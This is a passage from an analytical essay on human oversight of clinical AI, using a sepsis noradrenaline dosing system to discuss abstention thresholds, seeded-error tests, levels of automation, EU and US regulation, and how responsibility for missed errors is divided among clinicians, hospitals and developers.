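| Below 70% | 50 | 20 |

If the AI withholds everything below 70%, it stops 20 of the 60 errors. It stops 39 at 85% and 54 at 95%. A unit whose AI makes 288 decisions a day would receive about 14, 43 or 115 calls a day at these three thresholds. At 85%, about 11 of the 43 calls would concern a wrong output, and about six wrong doses a day would still go through. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong dose does and how many calls staff can answer properly.

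The six errors in the top row are the dangerous ones because no threshold at or below 95% would catch them. If the patient in the misplaced sensor case were in this sample, her case would probably be among them, because her reading of 55 looks ordinary. Drift can add to these errors, because an AI may remain just as confident after its inputs have changed.

Abstention therefore works better if something other than the AI's confidence can also trigger it, such as a missing input, a patient unlike those in the training data or conflicting sensor readings. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* recommends referring both low-confidence and unfamiliar cases to a human. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2023 test of the general idea by Dvijotham and colleagues, in which an AI learned when to defer to clinicians so that the pair would be more accurate. The safety case for the AI Clinician didn't include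 abstention, but Festor and colleagues suggested that future work combine the model's safety rules with a measure of its uncertainty.

### A seeded-error test

Monitoring can show that an AI makes errors, but only a test with known errors gives a direct measure of how many the staff catch. Suppose a unit plants 30 wrong recommendations among acceptable ones and its doctors catch 25. The detection rate is 25/30, or 83%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the detection rate, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

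(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this test, the unit caught 25 of 30 planted errors, or 83%. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is (0.833 + 0.064 ± 0.148) / 1.128, or about 66% to 93%. If the unit caught 20 of 30 a year later, the drop from 83% to 67% could still be due to chance. To estimate a rate near 83% to within about 5 percentage points, the unit would need more than 200 planted errors.

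The kinds of errors doctors catch matter as much as the total. A unit that catches all 20 tenfold overdoses and 5 of 10 smaller errors also scores 83%, but its doctors miss half of the smaller errors, which a good AI is more likely to make. The hospital needs the acceptable recommendations in the test to calculate the false override rate.

Patients are safe only if the test can't reach them. A wrong dose planted in a live record could lead someone to give it before the organisers step in. A hospital could run the test like this:

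1. Copy the normal screens and records into a separate system with no connection to live orders or pumps, and fill it with invented patients or past ones whose identities have been removed.
2. Ask specialists who won't take the test to confirm which recommendations are wrong and which are acceptable.
3. Tell staff that the test contains errors, but not how many or where.
4. Give them the time, interruptions and sources of information they would have on a normal shift, including at night.
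5. Record which recommendations they reject, what they look at first and how long they take.
6. Show them what they missed, and don't use the results to discipline anyone.

The test should contain a low proportion of errors, since people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. This means the test takes a lot of staff time. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, including 30 errors requires 1,000 recommendations, or about 17 hours of work at one minute each. Twenty doctors could share this in 50 minutes each, but each would see only one or two errors, so the result would describe the unit rather than any individual doctor. People who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual, so a detection rate of 83% is better read as what the staff can do than as what they do on an ordinary night.

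### Evidence for each level of automation

The evidence a hospital needs depends on what the AI is allowed to do. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that each increase in an AI's autonomy should require evidence of reliable behaviour. The AI would first monitor and alert, then make recommendations that people review, and finally take limited actions under continued supervision. The paper numbers these steps 1 to 3, but its step 3 is closest to level 2 on the Festor scale, which the table below uses. The table proposes tests for each level based on what the clinician has to do at that level, and its last column shows what researchers have actually tried.

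| Evidence | Level 1: AI suggests | Level 2: AI acts while watched | Level 3: AI acts and calls for help | What has been tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent trial | Accuracy, calibration and subgroups | Also whether data arrive in time to act on | Also how often it would call, and which errors it would not call about | 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, of many kinds of AI |
| Dangerous scenarios | Past records | Also sensor and pump faults on a simulated patient | Also faults that should make the AI call | The AI Clinician, on past records only |
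| Judgments recorded before the AI's answer | A sample of live cases | Simulated cases, since the AI doesn't wait | Simulated cases and later audits | Experiments; the error-overlap audit is only a proposal |
| Seeded errors | Share of wrong recommendations caught | Share of faults caught, and minutes taken | Share of calls answered in time, and of errors found in audits | Similar experiments at level 1, including simulated sepsis dosing |
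| Continuous logging | Inputs, outputs and overrides | Also every action and interruption | Also every call and response | A three-month pilot of an alert system in Bern |

Evidence from one level can't be reused at the next, because staff don't judge each dose when a pump runs at level 2. Before moving a dosing system from level 1 to level 2, a hospital would need to repeat the seeded-error test with a real pump connected to a simulated patient, and measure how long the nurse takes to stop the pump. At level 3, it would also need to plant faults that leave the AI confident, because level 3 depends on the AI calling for help and it won't do so for those faults.

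## Law, liability and the division of oversight duties

A hospital that knows how often its AI is wrong and how often its staff notice still has to decide who checks what and who is responsible for the errors they miss. European and American rules partly settle these questions, and both rely on the clinician, but in different ways.

### What European law asks of the person who checks

The EU's AI Act classes most clinical AI as "high-risk", according to *The EU AI Act*. For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the AI, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

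- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last two abilities work differently at different levels of automation. At level 1, a doctor overrides a noradrenaline recommendation by not following it. At level 2, she needs the stop button, but a pump that switched off would leave a patient in shock without the drug. The safe state is probably a constant dose, with an alert to the nurse. Reversing an output is also easier for some treatments than others. Noradrenaline wears off within minutes, but doctors can't quickly remove two litres of fluid.

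The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, and this clause may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments with clinicians support their argument, since wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. A provider might satisfy the clause with an on-screen warning, even if doctors on the ward have 75 seconds for each recommendation.

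Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. It requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Medical AI has no equivalent rule. A second checker wouldn't help the woman with the misplaced sensor if both people read the same monitor, but would if one of them measured her blood pressure with an arm cuff.

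The Act calls a hospital that uses an AI a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A unit that must suspend its dosing system at short notice needs staff who can still set doses themselves.

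The Act leaves two gaps that affect checking. First, the two articles cover three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight in the commentary that Duke Health summarises, but the fourth, time, is at most implied by "support", and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore give a trained nurse full authority to stop the pump but also assign her three other patients, which might leave her too little time to check it. Second, the minimum period for keeping logs is short, so a unit that wants to compare this year's overrides with last year's has to keep its logs for longer than the Act requires.

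### The delay to 2028

Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original AI Act would have applied all its rules by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended it because technical standards and national authorities were late. High-risk AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, CMS, lists medical devices among these products. The hospital's own duties start on the same date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

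Hospitals could probably use the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in an EU study cited in the compliance guide. In the meantime, hospitals have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer, although AI medical devices must still meet the EU's medical device rules on safety and performance.

The amendment also softens a rule that already applies. Organisations that use AI now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, rather than ensure that this understanding is sufficient. From 2028, Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems.

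Another change narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI inside a product is high-risk. An AI now qualifies only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes functions that serve only convenience, automation or better performance. Classification therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes its own product. Khan and Saeed had already noticed this weakness in how European rules distinguish informing a decision from driving one. Dosing software would more likely be a medical device in its own right, in which case this change should matter less.

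### How US rules use the clinician's review

In the United States, the clinician's ability to check the software helps determine whether it is a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA revised its interpretation of them in January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. In short, the software must:

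1. not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a continuous stream of measurements;
2. work from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as a single test result or a guideline;
3. support a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement;
4. enable her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

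For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the data it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including any missing or corrupted data. But a pressure reading of 55 from a sensor that hangs too low is neither missing nor visibly corrupted, so a product could meet all of these recommendations and still give the doctor no sign of the error.

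The agency considers software intended for a critical, time-sensitive task to fail the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to independently review the basis of the recommendation. The agency also says in its guidance that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

| Not a device, or the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Device |
| --- | --- |
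| Several options for intravenous fluids, based on a hospital patient's daily blood test | A warning of deterioration, based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings |
| A patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | The risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| A recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| A prioritised list of treatments for an irregular heart rhythm | An alarm for sepsis or stroke |

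An AI that recommends a noradrenaline dose would fail at least three of the criteria because it analyses repeated pressure readings, gives one specific dose, and supports an urgent decision. It would so be a device even at level 1, where it only makes suggestions. Festor and colleagues thought that level 1 placed fairly low demands on the AI because a doctor decides. The FDA's position is more cautious, and more realistic given how many errors clinicians miss at level 1.

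The FDA's revised guidance moves urgency from the third criterion, where it was in 2022, to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The examples suggest that a prediction for the next day counts as time-critical, but leave developers unsure whether a prediction three days ahead does.

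A bigger weakness is that the fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to enable. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability, so a product can stay outside device regulation without anyone measuring how many of its errors clinicians catch. Clinicians' checks matter most for such products because the FDA examines them least.

The third criterion also favours a list of options over a single answer, on the theory that a list leaves the decision to the clinician. But the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial rejected fewer wrong first choices when they saw a ranked list. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason to test whether lists preserve judgement before basing a rule on that assumption.

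### Blame for accepting and blame for overruling

Critics of clinician oversight say that it turns clinicians into "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for a system's errors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. There is some evidence that the public assigns blame this way. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the perception that the human operator controls the technology.

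Blaming a clinician for an error she had no means of finding is unfair, and it could also make her checks worse. If she expects blame however carefully she checks, careful checking protects her less. She may put her effort into documenting that she reviewed the output, or avoid a useful tool. She may also reject anything she can't fully verify, which would raise both her detection rate and her false override rate.

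Overruling the AI carries a legal risk too. Bettelheim describes a study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, in which mock jurors considered two simulated malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

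Jurors would have found against some of the radiologists even without the AI, so these percentages don't measure its effect alone. The AI was also right in both cases. Real courts would likewise mostly see cases in which the doctor was wrong to overrule the AI, because a doctor who correctly overrules one rarely ends up with an injured patient and a lawsuit. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents, so nobody knows how closely real verdicts will match those of the mock juries.

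If doctors believe the risk is real, they have a reason to accept flags they think are wrong. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. In intensive care, the record for the woman with the misplaced sensor would show a pressure of 55 and that the doctor declined a recommendation to raise the dose. If the patient later died of something else, the record would look bad in court. The doctor could protect herself by recording the cuff reading that justified her decision, which a good check also requires.

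Two other findings by Bernstein and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the pressure. First, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. About seven in eight patients flagged by the first Epic sepsis model did not have sepsis, and a jury that knew this might judge a doctor who dismissed an alert differently. Data from a hospital's silent trial could therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients. Second, double-checking AI results could reduce malpractice risk, although doctors would need time to do it.

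In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure would help clinicians check AI outputs. Complete protection from liability could weaken checking, because doctors would have one less reason to look for errors they could easily find. Protecting clinicians only from liability for errors that a reasonable check would miss would avoid this, but courts would need evidence of what such a check can find, which could come from tests that plant known errors in AI outputs.

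### Three positions on who should be responsible

The first position is to strengthen the clinician's review. Article 14 takes this approach. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors and dentists in legal disputes, says its framework for AI, like most others, relies on a clinician to validate and sign off the output. The best argument for this approach is that the clinician can get information the AI lacks, since only someone at the bedside can feel the patient's hand or see that the bed has moved.

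Training, explanations and requiring clinicians to make their own judgement first have not reliably improved error detection, and the viewpoint summarised by HIFA calls the resulting oversight symbolic. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price writes that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects modern medical practice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports his reasons, which are that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate AI, and that medical schools can teach the expertise but automation bias will remain. For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support.

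The second position is to move responsibility to developers and hospitals, in line with the criticism by Toro-Tobon and colleagues. Developers and hospitals can find failures that clinicians cannot see at the bedside. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. A hospital that tested the algorithm on its own patients could have discovered the failure.

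This position is harder to apply to smaller hospitals. Price notes that local testing takes expertise, infrastructure and staff, and that hospitals without these rely on their clinicians instead. The position also does little about errors that arise in a single patient's care. A developer can't see that someone has lowered the bed, but it can build a pump that compares two sensors. Making the developer responsible would help mainly by giving it a reason to pay for the second sensor.

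The third position is to let AI act alone in defined cases and to audit samples afterwards. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia and colleagues propose that an AI decide by itself on cases that meet set criteria and support the clinician on the rest. Price's long-term proposal is similar. He wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, as an independent tool for places where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then spot-check it once it is on the market.

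Testing the AI by itself would be valuable even if clinicians will always supervise it, because the results give the hospital an idea of how much harm would follow if their check failed. A trial in which attentive specialists correct the AI's mistakes does not show what happens at three in the morning, when one nurse is covering three beds.

Some evidence from screening supports delegation to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system found 87.2% of those with diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, with no specialist reading the images. It also describes a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44% compared with standard double reading. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was the same. Radiologists in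 the mammography trial still did some of the reading, but the results show that removing some human work need not reduce safety.

Sepsis dosing lacks the features that make delegation workable in screening. Specialists can agree on whether an image shows eye disease, and the patient can usually wait while someone reviews a doubtful result. An audit of noradrenaline doses would come too late to help the patients who received them. If an AI made 288 decisions a day, 1% of them wrong, and experts audited a random 5%, the audit would include about one wrong dose a week, which the experts might not recognise. About 20 wrong doses would have reached patients in that time.

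### When overruling the AI does harm

Supporters of delegation can also argue that a clinician's check may make decisions worse. If the AI is right more often than the clinician, many of her overrides will replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in which Microsoft AI's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

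If the physicians' errors on the emergency cases were independent of the system's, the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 42 of 100 cases, and the reverse would be true in about 9. A physician who always kept her own answer would therefore reject good advice far more often than bad advice. These numbers are only a rough guide, because in practice the errors overlap and a physician may know when to trust herself.

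Whether overrides help depends on how often the AI is wrong (p), the detection rate (d) and the false override rate (f). If every rejected error becomes a correct answer, and every rejected correct answer becomes an error, then overrides do more good than harm when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

In Spitzer's trial, when the AI explained its reasoning step by step, radiologists rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses and 6% to 9% of its correct ones. At those rates, overriding the AI would improve accuracy only if it was wrong more than about 8% to 11% of the time. It was wrong more often than this, yet the radiologists did no better on average than the AI alone. Presumably they often replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, so the real break-even point is higher than 8% to 11%.

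*Augmentation or erosion?* reports another example, a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI alone can outperform humans who have access to it, but adds that studies showing this reflect neither the breadth nor the depth of clinical practice.

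Microsoft's study has the same limit. It used simulated cases, so the AI received prepared answers and test results rather than data from a real bedside, where someone may have lowered the bed. The study also compared physicians with the AI and did not measure what happened when physicians overruled it.

The argument is weaker still for sepsis dosing. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but several doses may be acceptable, so a doctor who rejects an acceptable 0.17 and gives 0.15 has probably done no harm. Nobody has shown that an AI chooses sepsis doses better than intensive care doctors. The argument is stronger at level 2, where each override interrupts a treatment.

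Each of the three positions works only for some errors. Bedside checks suit faults in a single patient's data. Hospitals and developers are better placed to find patterns across many patients. Delegation suits tasks that have an agreed answer and allow time to correct mistakes.

### A framework with three layers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a way to combine these positions. They describe human oversight as a deliberate activity that organisations have to assign to particular people, and divide it into at least three layers:

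- Real-time oversight: someone monitors individual outputs and can change or stop them before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight: developers, safety officers or senior clinicians look at results across many cases, then retrain the AI or change how people use it.
- Compliance oversight: someone makes sure that the other two layers meet legal and contractual requirements.

To monitor effectively, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and there must be an action that is feasible in the situation. With the misplaced sensor, overseers lack the right information because the monitor doesn't show that its reading is wrong, so better training in how to interpret the screen would not fix the problem.

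Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to insulin pumps that respond to a glucose sensor, the closest of their four examples to the noradrenaline pump. The patient provides the real-time layer of oversight. She compares the pump's decisions with how she feels, checks her blood glucose with a finger prick if the two don't match, and can turn the automation off. In the systemic layer, clinicians review the data every few months and manufacturers update the software. A sedated patient in intensive care can't report that she feels unwell, so the nurse needs another independent source to check the pump against, such as the blood pressure cuff.

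Another example, on hiring, showed that two designated overseers might each leave the task to the other. A nurse and a doctor caring for the same patient could do the same. The framework is useful for finding such gaps, but Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that use it catch more errors or harm fewer people.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, an expert consensus by Cecconi and colleagues (2025), describes most AI tools for intensive care as poorly validated. It calls for a risk-aware approach to introducing them, including education for clinicians. These aims are general, so each unit still has to turn them into duties for particular people.

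### Who would do what for the septic patient

For the noradrenaline system, the duties could be divided as follows.

| Who | Level 1: AI suggests | Level 2: AI acts while watched | Level 3: AI acts and calls for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | Checks the pressure with a cuff before any large change | Watches the dose as well as the pressure, and can switch the pump to a constant dose | Answers calls within minutes and takes over |
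| Doctor | Decides on the dose and notes the reason for overruling | Sets the target and the dose limits, and approves any change to them | Also decides which patients the system may treat alone |
| Hospital safety lead | Limits how many recommendations need review, and tests how many errors staff catch | Makes sure a nurse is free to watch, and tests how quickly staff notice pump and sensor faults | Measures response times, audits doses and suspends the system if necessary |
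| Developer | Shows where each reading came from and how old it is | Builds in dose limits, a second sensor and a safe fallback | Shows that the system calls for help when its data are wrong |
| Compliance officer | Checks training records and logs | Checks that actual staffing matches the approved plan | Checks that someone answers every call and acts on audit findings |

At level 1, the nurse and the doctor can reasonably share the duty to catch the misplaced sensor, as long as one of them is clearly responsible for the cuff reading. The system would recommend raising the dose from 0.15 to 0.20, an increase of a third, and the unit could require a cuff reading before any change that large. If the doctor had time for this check but skipped it, it would be fair to hold her responsible. If the unit expected her to review 48 recommendations an hour, much of the responsibility would belong to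 the hospital.

At level 2 the dose rises before anyone has approved it. The nurse can catch the error only if she is free to watch and has a reason to doubt the monitor, so the pump should prompt her to take a cuff reading after a rise of that size. The hospital also needs a night-shift rule that returns the system to making suggestions when no nurse is free to watch, because otherwise it will run at level 3 without that level's safeguards.

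At level 3, the nurse's duty begins when the system alerts her. A steady reading of 55 may never trigger an alert, so she can't fairly be held responsible for an error she wasn't alerted to. The developer would have to build in an automatic comparison with the cuff, and the hospital would have to test it with a simulated patient before using the system. Article 14 appears to allow this arrangement because it adjusts oversight to the level of autonomy. Article 14 would be much harder to reconcile with level 4, where no human is left to press the stop button.
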